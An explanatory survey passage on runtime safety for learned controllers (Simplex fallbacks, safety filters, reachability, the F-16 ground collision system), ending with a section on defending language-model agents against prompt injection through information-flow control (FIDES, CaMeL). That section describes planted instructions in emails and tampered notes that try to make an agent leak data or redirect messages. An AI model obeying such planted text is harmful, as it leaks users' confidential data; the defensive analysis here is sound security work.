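| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

The 71,000 retraining updates helped more than ordinary training on a further three million samples, presumably because the updates came from situations the controller handled badly. However, the obstacles stood in the same places in training and testing, so the figures are weaker evidence of how the rover would do elsewhere.

The pancreas experiment started with a deliberately undertrained controller. Of the first 400 runs, 250 needed an override, and none of the remaining 9,600 did. The controller's average score rose from 824 to 2,402. Most of this gain came from longer runs, because a test run ended at the first action that needed an override. The score per step rose by about a quarter.

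The choice of training examples can decide whether the method works. In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pole. When the training data replaced each dangerous action with the fallback's action, the controllers had to be overridden in all 1,000 test runs. When the data included the dangerous actions with a penalty, the controllers never had to be overridden. A controller that is never penalized has no evidence of where the danger begins. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless favors retraining on the fallback's actions, because this requires no simulation or model of the machine. The two findings may be compatible, since the 2022 paper retrains a controller that has already learned from many of its own actions.

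Designers can also look for weaknesses before the system goes into service. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions that would make an experimental Boeing network stray from a runway's centre line. In some, the network left the runway, and retraining it on the results removed several of the failures. Cofer's taxiing demonstration instead allowed for the possibility that such a network might fail, drawing on F3269, ASTM's standard for bounding unmanned aircraft.

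### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have applied the method to physical machines and measured the resulting loss of capability. Nesti and colleagues built two systems in which the neural network and the safety functions shared a computer but ran in isolated compartments. The first balanced a rod upright on a motor-driven arm. Its decision module calculated an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region where the fallback was known to recover. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and gave control back only when it fell below 0.1. That threshold is about a third of the way from balance to the edge, because the index grows with the square of the deviation.

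The second system was a rover that drove down a corridor. It had three zones around each obstacle instead of a single switch. In the outer two, the fallback limited the rover to 1.5 and then 1 m/s, and in the innermost it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. Like Cofer's command to slow down, the outer zones let the system respond to a small risk without giving up the task. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones slowed the rover where the walls were close, and it still finished without a safety stop. The side zones were deliberately small because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger zones would have stopped the rover many times unnecessarily. The results come from individual runs, so they show that the design works but not how often it fails.

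*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) directly measured the effect of needless stops. In the simulated car, a network drives while a verified program uses lidar, which measures distance by laser, to look for obstacles. If the program finds a dangerous obstacle that the network has missed, the program brakes the car to a full stop. The researchers simulated such a miss by replaying the network's commands from an empty road, and ran each arrangement ten times.

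When an obstacle was in the car's lane, the unsupervised network crashed every time and the supervised car stopped every time. When the obstacle was beside the lane and the car could safely pass, the unsupervised network finished all ten runs and the supervised car finished one. The verified program could not determine which lane the obstacle was in, because safety standards do not let it use information from an unverified network. Since the rule permitted the car to drive on, the nine unfinished runs were almost entirely due to the supervisor. The experiment overstates this loss, because it ended each run at the first full stop, whereas a real car could start again.

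The researchers then let the verified program use the network's estimate of lane positions. For obstacles in the next lane, the program now only released the accelerator. The car finished seven runs out of ten, taking about 15 seconds compared with 10.5 for the unsupervised network, and still had no collisions.

They prove that this keeps the guarantee against missed obstacles as long as lane detection is correct and independent of obstacle detection. If both fail together, the system is less safe than with the original supervisor. For example, if each error has an even chance of passing from one part of the system to the next, the chance of a system failure is 50 per cent with the original supervisor, 62.5 per cent when the supervisor uses lane data, and 75 per cent with no supervisor. In the experiment, the lane and obstacle estimates came from one network using the same sensor data, so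 a designer who wanted to copy the arrangement should test whether they tend to fail together.

A second change lets the learned controller correct its plan. The verified program sends it the obstacle's location, requests a new plan, and brakes only if that plan is also unsafe. In another simulator, the car avoided the obstacle and finished in 29 of 39 runs. Retrying is harmless here because the program's check is sound. Wan and colleagues' warning about repeated proposals concerns gates that sometimes admit unsafe ones.

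### The F-16's ground collision system

In the US Air Force's F-16 fighters, the pilot is the unverified component. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented or focus on a target for too long. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System uses satellite positioning to compare the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear. The system does not need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious or has misjudged a dive.

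The system is timed to leave the pilot free to fly low, since pulling up early would interrupt attacks and training. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, says it acts "at the last instant". A stronger fallback pull-up lets the system wait longer. In a simplified calculation, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 m/s that takes one second to roll upright and then pulls 5 g loses about 340 metres. If the designers could count on only 4 g, the system would have to interrupt the pilot about 70 metres higher.

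According to Air Force Reserve Command, the automatic ground collision avoidance system was first installed operationally in 2013. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that refitting of two major F-16 versions began in September 2014, and that the system saved two pilots within four months of entering service, one of them in a steep strafing attack. A squadron commander quoted by SOFREP gave an early total of four pilots saved. Some rescues are hard to recognise. Air Combat Command describes a student's jet that recovered from a rapid descent. Only the cockpit recording showed that he had lost consciousness and the system had acted. The Air Force extended the system to the F-35 in 2019, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians maintaining it in March.

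Counts of rescued pilots measure only the benefit. To estimate the loss in capability, the Air Force would also need to know how many recoveries per thousand flight hours began when the pilot was about to pull up anyway. The cockpit recordings used to identify rescues could also be used to identify these recoveries.

### How the design fails

**The switch comes too late.** If the braking car's real delay is 0.8 seconds instead of the 0.5 the designer assumed, it needs 56 metres to stop. If it switches at 50, it hits the obstacle at almost 8 m/s. For reasons of time, Nesti and colleagues had their decision module for the rod check the current state instead of predicting the next one, so a bad command could in principle have carried the rod beyond recovery in a single step. This never happened in their tests, but they advise designers to include the prediction. Their control cycle had a limit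 of 4 milliseconds, and the slowest one they measured took 3.98, so they also made the module switch if the network's answer was late. Designers can usually detect late switching before it causes an accident by recording the distance left after each stop and comparing it with the calculated margin.

**The fallback is unsafe in some states.** A car on a wet road that can brake at only 3 m/s² would still be doing more than 12 m/s when it reached an obstacle 50 metres away, even if the switch came exactly on time. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, not a pedestrian who steps into the road. On track 2 of Luo and colleagues' experiment, the autopilot failed all 30 runs, as did the one-way arrangement that relied on it. A failure after a timely switch is a sign of an unsafe fallback, and running the fallback by itself from many states near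 the edge of R can reveal the problem early. Nesti and colleagues did this in simulation, varying the machine's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no state from which the fallback failed, although sampling cannot prove that none exists.

**The system switches back and forth without end.** This happens when the conditions for taking control and returning it are too close together. It shows in the number of switches per run, which on track 1 averaged 4.5 for the next-step score and 2.4 for Dynamic Simplex. A slower version is harder to notice in a safety record because it causes no collisions. The fallback stops a rover in front of a wall, the learned controller regains control and heads for the same wall, and the cycle repeats, so the rover never arrives. Phan and colleagues' fallback makes this less likely by turning the rover to a random safe heading before it moves again.

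A vehicle may also stay safe but become unable to finish its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most fallback methods check for collisions and road boundary violations, but not whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints with its remaining budget. A delivery robot that waits safely behind every obstacle until its battery runs out would pass these checks.

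## Correcting unsafe actions before they are carried out

A safety filter corrects one action at a time and leaves the learned component in charge of the rest, whereas a fallback controller takes over the whole machine, at least for a while. Suppose a network's command is to steer a car 12 degrees to the left, but anything beyond 8 degrees would take it off the road. The filter sends 8 degrees to the wheels, then checks the network's next command in the same way a fraction of a second later. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies this to racing cars, a demanding case because they run close to their physical limits and every needless correction loses time.

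### The safe set and the perfect filter

The designer starts with the failure set, the states that must never occur, such as a car touching a wall. A filter has to do more than keep the next state out of this set. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which a catastrophe is unavoidable. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² but cannot swerve. At 20 m/s it needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall at that speed, it will hit the wall at about 9 m/s even with full braking. That state is outside the safe set, although it is not in the failure set.

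An action is safe in a given state if it is certain to keep the machine in the safe set. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the car can hold its speed for the next tenth of a second, or even accelerate a little, and still be able to stop. At 26 metres, the only safe actions are to brake at about 4 m/s² or harder.

A perfect filter changes an action only if the action would take the machine out of the safe set. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter passes on when the component proposes action a in state s. For every state in the safe set, a perfect filter meets two conditions:

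- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the component proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a if the proposed action is already safe.

With the car at 26 metres, a perfect filter lets through a command to brake at 6 m/s², but replaces a command to hold speed with one that brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The definition does not specify which replacement to use. Many filters pick the safe action closest to the proposal, and others use the fallback's action for that step.

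*Human-AI Safety* extends the idea to conversation. In its example, a hypothetical filter changes an AI assistant's reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user is harmed. Here the state includes what the user knows and will do next, which is much harder to model than a braking car.

### Three ways to build a filter

One method applies the Simplex switching condition to each proposed action by simulating ahead. The filter allows the action if the simulated fallback could then bring the machine to a known safe state, such as a standstill. A predictive filter goes further and searches for any sequence of actions that ends in a known safe state. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used a predictive filter on a simulated drone. Fifty times a second, it planned 20 steps ahead, chose the safe plan that changed the proposed action least,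 and carried out only the first step of that plan.

Such a filter blocks some safe actions if its fallback is weak or it looks only a short way ahead. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares how permissive three such designs are by the set of states in which each one stays inactive.

Another method uses a control barrier function, a formula b that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast b may fall:

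db/dt ≥ −α · b,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, b is large and the condition rarely matters. At the edge, b may not fall at all. For the car, let b be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 20 m/s and 35 metres from the wall, b is 10 metres. With α = 1 per second, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, although it could safely accelerate. With α = 2, it may hold its speed. A small α therefore gives early, gentle corrections and a slower trip, and a large α brings the filter closer to a perfect one. The filter needs little computing while the machine runs, but someone has to find a suitable b, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe as an active area of research.

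Reachability analysis calculates the safe set itself. Let g(s) be the margin to failure in state s, which is negative if the machine has failed. Let V(s) be the smallest margin the machine will ever have from s onwards if it always takes the safest action. Then

V(s) = min { g(s), max over a of V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The program sets V equal to g everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until V stops changing. Each round extends the reach of a failure one step further back in time, first to the states from which a crash is one step away and unavoidable, then to those two steps away, and so on. The safe set consists of all states where V is not negative, so an exact calculation gives a perfect filter.

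| Method | What the designer must supply | Work at each step | Safe actions it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating ahead | A model of the machine, and a fallback or known safe end state | Simulate or optimise a whole path | Those from which the fallback cannot recover in the time simulated |
| Control barrier function | The function b and a value for α | Solve a small optimisation problem | Those that approach the edge faster than α allows |
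| Reachability | A model or simulator, and a long calculation in advance | Look up or estimate V | None, if the calculation is exact |

All three methods depend on conditions that the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists for filters in general. The filter must finish its calculation before the control deadline, work from recent estimates of the machine's state with justified error limits, and have a fallback for when it finds no answer.

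### What a perfect filter costs

Suppose a delivery robot must never risk disaster and can take one of three routes. The fastest is worth 10 but risks disaster. The other two are safe; one is worth 8, and the slowest is worth 5.

| Supervisor | Routes it allows | Best value | Cost of the rule | Cost of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect filter | The routes worth 8 and 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
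| Cautious filter | The route worth 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Even the perfect filter loses 2 points, because the fastest route breaks the rule. A more permissive filter could recover 3 of the 5 points lost with the cautious one.

Donggeon Oh, Duy Nguyen, Haimin Hu and Jaime Fisac proved a general version of this result in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, by trial and error with a numerical reward. The ideal safe policy is the best of all the policies that never fail, but no practical algorithm can pick it out directly. The alternative is to put a perfect filter between the policy and the machine, train the policy with an ordinary algorithm, and keep the same filter in use afterwards. The theorem has three parts:

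1. The machine never fails during training, however bad the policy is at first.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
3. If the trained policy comes within ε of the best reward possible with the filter, the filtered policy also comes within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The proof of the third part compares two equations. Let V(s) now be the highest long-run reward that a policy can collect from state s. For policies that never fail,

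V(s) = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ].

Here r is the reward for the step, E is the average over chance, and γ is the discount factor, which is below 1. With the filter in place, the policy may propose any action, but the machine carries out φ(s, a):

V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′) ].

The filter turns every proposal into a safe action, so it cannot raise the maximum above that of the best safe policy. It leaves safe actions unchanged, so the policy can still take any of them by proposing it, and the filter cannot lower the maximum either. The two equations are therefore the same, and they have only one solution because γ is below 1.

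The proof also shows how imperfect filters fail. If a filter is too cautious, the policy cannot take some safe actions, whatever it proposes. If a filter has gaps, some unsafe actions reach the machine, and training will favour them if they earn more reward.

The theorem assumes that the machine starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that the probabilities governing rewards and the effects of actions do not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. A filter calculated for dry roads would not be perfect in the rain. But the designer needs to build the filter only once for a given machine and failure set, and can then use it to train any number of policies for different tasks.

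The result describes long-run behavior and doesn't include an estimate of how much training a policy needs to reach it. In principle, the choice of replacement action doesn't matter once a policy is well trained, because the policy proposes the best safe action itself. The problem described in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, in which many small corrections add up to a large one, applies to policies that keep proposing unsafe actions.

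### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot problems. In both, a small wheeled robot had to stay inside a square wall. In the Goal task, it had to drive to a target while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle. They trained every method five times with different random seeds, for 100,000 practice steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

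Two filters used the same learned parts, a fallback policy and an estimate of the value function V. The value-based filter switched to the fallback when the estimated value of the current state was too low. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action only if the simulated robot slowed almost to a standstill. A stationary robot cannot hit anything, so this check is sound even though the fallback is learned.

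The researchers compared the filtered policies with two unfiltered methods. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that the filtered policies also used, with the practice run ending at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which maximises reward while keeping the average number of violations under a limit. This limit allows rare failures, whereas the theorem concerns policies that never fail.

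The rollout-based filter had no violations in any run. The value-based filter had some, because its estimate of V was imperfect, but fewer than either unfiltered method. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and SAC had the most on Circle.

Filtering did not lower the reward. On Goal, both filtered policies matched or exceeded SAC, and CPO caught up only after much more training. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more reward than the others and learned faster. The researchers suggest that the filter kept the robot from spending training time on crashes, since moving fast near the circle often ends in hitting the wall.

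These results fit the theorem but only partly test it. Nobody knows the best safe reward on either task, so the experiments cannot show how close the filtered policies came to it. The circle also lies inside the wall, so the fastest driving probably does not require breaking the rule. The tasks therefore resemble a version of the route example in which the best route was already safe, and the rule would reduce the reward only a little under any filter. The count of violations also leaves out the training of the filters. The learned fallback took two million simulated steps to train, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policies. That training is harmless in a simulator but would matter to a designer who could train only on the real machine.

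### Policies trained without their filter

Designers often add a filter to a component that is already finished. In the route example, a robot that learned without a filter would always propose the route worth 10, and a perfect filter would always replace it. If the replacement were the slowest route, the robot would earn 5, although the filter would have allowed a route worth 8. The robot would then lose 3 points even though the filter permits everything the rule permits.

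Several experiments have measured losses of this kind. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to follow a figure of eight, with and without the filter, and flew real drones with policies from both types of training. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four-legged robots played a touchdown game in which a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot car on a version of the Circle task. In the table, higher figures are better.

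| Task | Trained and run without a filter | Filter added after training | Filter in training and in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone (reward, at most 250) | 222.1 | 200.2 | 214.1 |
| Real drone (reward, at most 375) | not reported | 263.5 | 316.1 |
| Touchdown game, attack and defence (games won) | 68.1% | 46.0% | 77.5% |
| Robot car on a circle (reward) | not reported | 9.0 | 19.2 |

In the drone simulation, adding the filter after training lowered the reward by 21.9 points. Training with the filter reduced the loss to 8.0 points, so almost two thirds of the original loss came from the mismatch between policy and filter. Part of the remaining loss came from the rule itself, because the drone had to stay within limits 5 per cent smaller than the path it was supposed to fly. The rewards varied by about 14 to 17 points between runs, so these shares are rough.

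The researchers recovered much of the loss by training the drone without the filter but subtracting a penalty for each violation. With the filter added afterwards, the drone scored 210.3 in simulation. In real flight, the best policy of this kind scored 311.7. Training with the filter still had the advantage of nearly eliminating violations during training. They occurred in 0.2 per cent of steps, compared with 83 per cent with neither the filter nor a penalty.

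The touchdown figures are for policies whose practice games ended at the first violation. Adding the filter cut their win rate by 22 percentage points, while the share of games without a violation stayed at about 69 per cent. Policies from three other training methods all became safer with the filter, but two of them won less often and one won more. In a symmetric version of the game, where both robots tried to score, filters changed the win rates by at most 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the drops in performance to the policies repeatedly proposing unsafe actions in some states, which makes the filter intervene often.

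This can also make a machine oscillate at a limit, an effect engineers call chattering, much as a Simplex system can switch back and forth between its controllers. According to *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023), a filter that compares only the next action with the proposal makes chattering worse, because it may let the machine come very close to the limit and then need a large correction. The paper proposes a filter that considers several future steps when it chooses the smallest correction. In the drone simulation, training with the filter also reduced the measure of how abruptly the commands changed, from 16.4 to 7.5.

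A filtered machine can also stop making progress without oscillating. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* tests this on a simulated car that could park in any of four places, with a wall blocking the way to the places the learned policy preferred. A filter that corrected only the policy's preferred manoeuvre stopped the car safely in front of the wall, but the car never reached a parking place in 50 runs. A filter that considered all four manoeuvres at once found another place in almost every run. When it planned two seconds ahead, it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs, half of which had no wall, and there were no collisions. The designer of a filter for an existing policy should therefore get several options from the policy where possible.

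Training with the filter creates its own problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A filter that picks the closest safe action can turn many different proposals into the same one. In the car example, commands to hold speed, accelerate gently and accelerate hard would all become a command to brake at 4 m/s². All three then earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from it that one was closer to safe than another. The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

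Designers have to choose how heavily to weight the penalty. With a weight of 1, the simulated drone earned its highest reward, 214.1, with the filter, but only 31.2 when the researchers removed it, because the policy had come to rely on the filter. With a weight of 10, the drone earned 210.7 with or without the filter, although without it the reward varied widely between runs and the drone still committed violations. A weight of 100 reduced the reward to about 202. A designer who worries that the filter may fail in service might accept the slightly lower reward at a weight of 10.

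Filtering also slows training. Each simulated step took about five times as long with the drone's predictive filter, although the policy needed fewer steps. The filter added only about 14 per cent to the time in the more realistic simulation that the researchers used for the real drones, because each step was already slow.

### Filters that are only approximately perfect

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that a perfect filter exists. Oh and colleagues report that the exact reachability calculation does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. The table for V becomes too large. With 50 grid points per dimension, it has about 6 million entries for four dimensions, almost 16 billion for six and almost 800 billion for seven. The simulated drone's state has 12 dimensions, and a walking robot's has many more.

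Researchers therefore train a neural network to estimate V, so the filter is itself a learned component, and its errors can let unsafe actions through. Wu and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for two competing players, in which each player, given perfect filters, has a strategy that no safe alternative can exploit. But the filter they used was learned, and their own robots still broke a safety rule in 10 per cent of the symmetric games and 12 per cent of the others. They leave open how much an imperfect filter weakens the theorem.

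Zhang and colleagues' method, FAITH, trains a filter and a policy together. One network estimates how much harm will follow an action, and another learns to make the smallest correction that keeps the estimate acceptable. Assuming a perfect filter, they obtain the same result as Oh and colleagues. They also state the same limitation, that the result is not guaranteed for the controller they deploy because of learning errors and approximations in training.

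One of their experiments measures how much performance is lost with filters of different quality, in a task where a formula gives the best safe controller. An object moves along a line with limited acceleration. It must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but it earns the most reward 2 units away. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Reward | Runs kept safe |
|---|---|---|
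| Best safe controller, from the formula | −219.4 | 100% |
| Policy trained with an exact barrier function | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% |
| FAITH, policy trained without the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% |
| Policy trained with a simplified barrier, α = 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Policy trained with a simplified barrier, α = 3 | −187.5 | 0% |

With the exact barrier, the supervisor reduces performance by almost nothing, as the theorem predicts. FAITH's learned filter reduces it by about 0.6 per cent, and the cautious barrier by about 10 per cent. The simplified barrier ignores the limit on acceleration, so with α = 3 it lets the object approach the edge too fast to stop. The policy trained with it outperformed the best possible safe controller, and every run was unsafe. A designer who can calculate or estimate the best safe performance should treat any result above it as a sign of a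 gap in the filter.

Zhang and colleagues then tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk at a commanded speed without entering areas where people might stand. Without a filter, the robot stayed out of these areas in 80 per cent of 4,096 runs. With FAITH, it stayed out in 99.95 per cent, failing about twice, and kept 97 per cent of the reward it earned without the filter.

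They compared FAITH with barrier functions that used a simplified model of the robot. The two most cautious barrier settings were as safe as FAITH but kept only 86 and 90 per cent of the reward. A setting with α = 1 kept as much reward as FAITH but failed in about 12 runs, compared with two for FAITH. With α = 5, the reward barely rose and more than 200 runs failed. The gap between FAITH and the cautious barriers overstates the benefit of a learned filter, because the policy used with the barriers had been trained without them.

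The learned filter is also fast. The researchers replaced the correcting network with a search through 1,025 sampled actions at each step. The search took 18 times as long and, on the robot car, reduced the share of safe runs from 100 to 97 per cent.

In the humanoid experiments, the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run, sometimes so hard that it may have had no safe action left, a situation the theorem excludes. A filter that can only choose among safe actions has nothing to choose from in such a state. FAITH's training heavily penalises predicted harm, so its filter moves towards the least harmful action instead. The robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area, since only entering the area counted as a failure.

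FAITH was only slightly safer than the most cautious barrier, keeping 85.5 per cent of the pushed runs safe against 84.5 per cent, but it earned about 30 per cent less reward. In the runs where every method failed, it entered the protected area about 7 per cent less deeply than the best barrier, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. On a real humanoid, with boxes in place of a person, the controller recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. The researchers present these trials as demonstrations and give no failure rate.

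## Limiting what a language-model agent may do with untrusted data

A filter on a car can check a steering command against the car's speed and position. But the same action by an agent may be right or harmful depending on where the instruction came from. For example, sending a contract to an outside address is ordinary work if the user asked for it, but a leak if the instruction came from a web page the agent read.

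A language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and whatever the agent has fetched from emails, files and web pages as a single stream of text. The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream while safely treating the rest as information.

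Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions or add a classifier to detect them. Both methods make an agent less likely to be misdirected, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues defeated a combination of two such defences every time and twelve others with similar ease.

In information-flow control, an ordinary program rather than the model decides which tool calls to allow. The program tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and refuses calls that break fixed rules about that data. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of the idea for conventional software in 1976.

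### Labels and rules

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, the Microsoft design discussed earlier, which labels all data an agent handles. One part of the label marks the data as trusted, such as the user's request, or untrusted, such as the body of an email from a stranger. The other part records who may read the data, either by marking it public or secret or by listing the people allowed.

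When the agent derives something new from two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label:

| One piece | Another piece | Anything derived from both |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Public | Secret | Secret |
| Ana, Ben and Carla may read it | Ben, Carla and Dan may read it | Only Ben and Carla may read it |

If ⊔ stands for this way of combining labels, and a model has read messages m₁ to mₙ, then

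label(output) = label(m₁) ⊔ label(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ).

The formula includes every message because nobody can yet determine precisely which parts of the input a language model used. A single untrusted email therefore makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. Security researchers call this "label creep". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that if every piece of data ends up with every label, tracking the labels becomes pointless.

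Before each tool call, the program checks the labels against a policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues use two basic policies:

- **Trusted action:** the call goes ahead only if the agent decided on it from trusted data alone.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data somewhere goes ahead only if every recipient may read that data.

Two policies can limit an agent's tool calls. The trusted-action policy allows a call only if untrusted data has not influenced it, and the other policy allows data to go only to people entitled to it. Harmless tools, such as a calendar search, need not meet either policy, but a bank transfer must meet the trusted-action policy. In Kolluri and colleagues' experiments, a message had to meet one of the two. A user can therefore choose to send a secret to anyone, and an agent that has read untrusted text can still write to people who are entitled to the data.

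The guarantee covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent posts a public notice only when a confidential report contains bad news, the notice reveals that there is bad news, whatever its wording. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

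### One email task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to Ana on Slack. If the agent reads the emails itself, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks the message to Ana.

FIDES avoids this by dividing the work between two models, a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, while an isolated model without tools processes untrusted text.

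1. The planner calls the email tool and requests three messages.
2. The program stores the untrusted text of the emails and gives the planner placeholders, such as "body of email 1".
3. The planner asks the isolated model to summarise the text behind the placeholders. The summary is untrusted too, so the program stores it and returns another placeholder.
4. The planner calls the messaging tool, with Ana as the recipient and the summary's placeholder as the text.
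5. The program checks the call. The planner has seen only trusted text, so its choice of tool and recipient is trusted, and the policy for this tool lets the message itself be untrusted. The program inserts the summary and sends it.

An instruction in one of the emails to forward the mailbox to a stranger may mislead the isolated model, but that model can't send anything, and the instruction never reaches the planner. The attacker can still make the summary wrong. A designer who can't accept that risk could require the message text to be trusted as well, but this would block the task.

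Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built another system, CaMeL, on the same division. Its planner writes the whole plan as a short program before the system reads the emails. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter that runs this program records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and a policy allows or denies each tool call.

These records close a gap in Willison's original pattern. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The isolated model has to extract the address, so someone who tampered with the notes could substitute another one. CaMeL records that the address came from the notes. It sends the document if the user already trusts that address, and otherwise can ask the user to approve the message.

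### What the rules cost

In tests on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successful attacks on a basic agent with neither placeholders nor rules. With FIDES's placeholders but no rules, 21 attacks succeeded, and with both, none did.

Studies of CaMeL also report no successful attacks, but a large loss of completed tasks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare CaMeL's published completion rate of 53.6 per cent, using GPT-4o, with 83.0 per cent for an undefended agent. They could not fully reproduce the published result. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL's released code through an adapter, in which CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and stopped all 629 attacks, while SecureClaw completed 59 tasks and let 4 attacks through. Both papers propose rival defences. An organisation whose attackers can try thousands of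 times may still prefer CaMeL.

Part of the loss depends on how well developers document the tools. CaMeL's planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the output format in advance. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and CaMeL needs it to reach a reasonable completion rate. Adding it takes developers modest work, once for each set of tools.

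CaMeL also uses more computing. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues found that it used 2.82 times the usual number of input tokens (the units of text providers charge for) and 2.73 times the usual number of output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. For agents that operate a desktop computer, input grows less but output grows far more. In a test on 17 desktop tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), input rose from 1.8 to 3.0 million tokens and output from about 13,000 to 456,000. The planner can't look at the screen, so it has to write a long plan that covers the many ways the screen might change. The defended agent also had up to five attempts at each task, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

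The FIDES experiments help distinguish the capability lost to the rule from the capability lost to the supervisor. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed without approvals. The last column gives the share of tasks whose steps the planner can decide without reading untrusted data, which is roughly the share a perfect planner could complete under the rules.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, with rules | FIDES, no rules | FIDES, with rules | Possible under the rules |
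|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 95.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 90.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 | 57.1 |

In banking, FIDES's task completion rate is within four percentage points of what the rules permit, so the rules cause nearly all of its loss relative to the basic agent. In office work, the rules would permit 95 per cent of tasks but FIDES completes 59 per cent, so the loss comes from the supervisor and from the model's difficulty in working with it.

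Placeholders lower the basic agent's completion rate by about 24 points, averaged over the four types, before the program blocks anything. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o confused the names of placeholders and didn't consistently use the isolated model when it should have. With o1, which is better at reasoning, the loss was 6.3 points. This loss therefore depends on the planner and may shrink as models improve, but the limit in the last column will not.

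The basic agent lost no capability on travel tasks when the researchers added the policies, because they let many travel tools run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks. Policies that match the real risk of each tool can limit an agent with very little loss of capability.

### Tasks whose plan depends on the data

Success rates fall most on tasks where the agent has to read untrusted data to know what to do next. These make up 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks, but about 43 per cent of its messaging tasks and 44 per cent of its banking tasks. For example, a user may ask the agent to read a letter from the landlord and make the changes it describes. Reading the letter makes the agent's context untrusted, and the program then blocks any change to a payment. Costa and colleagues say that most of the failures they examined happened because the program blocked an action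 as intended.

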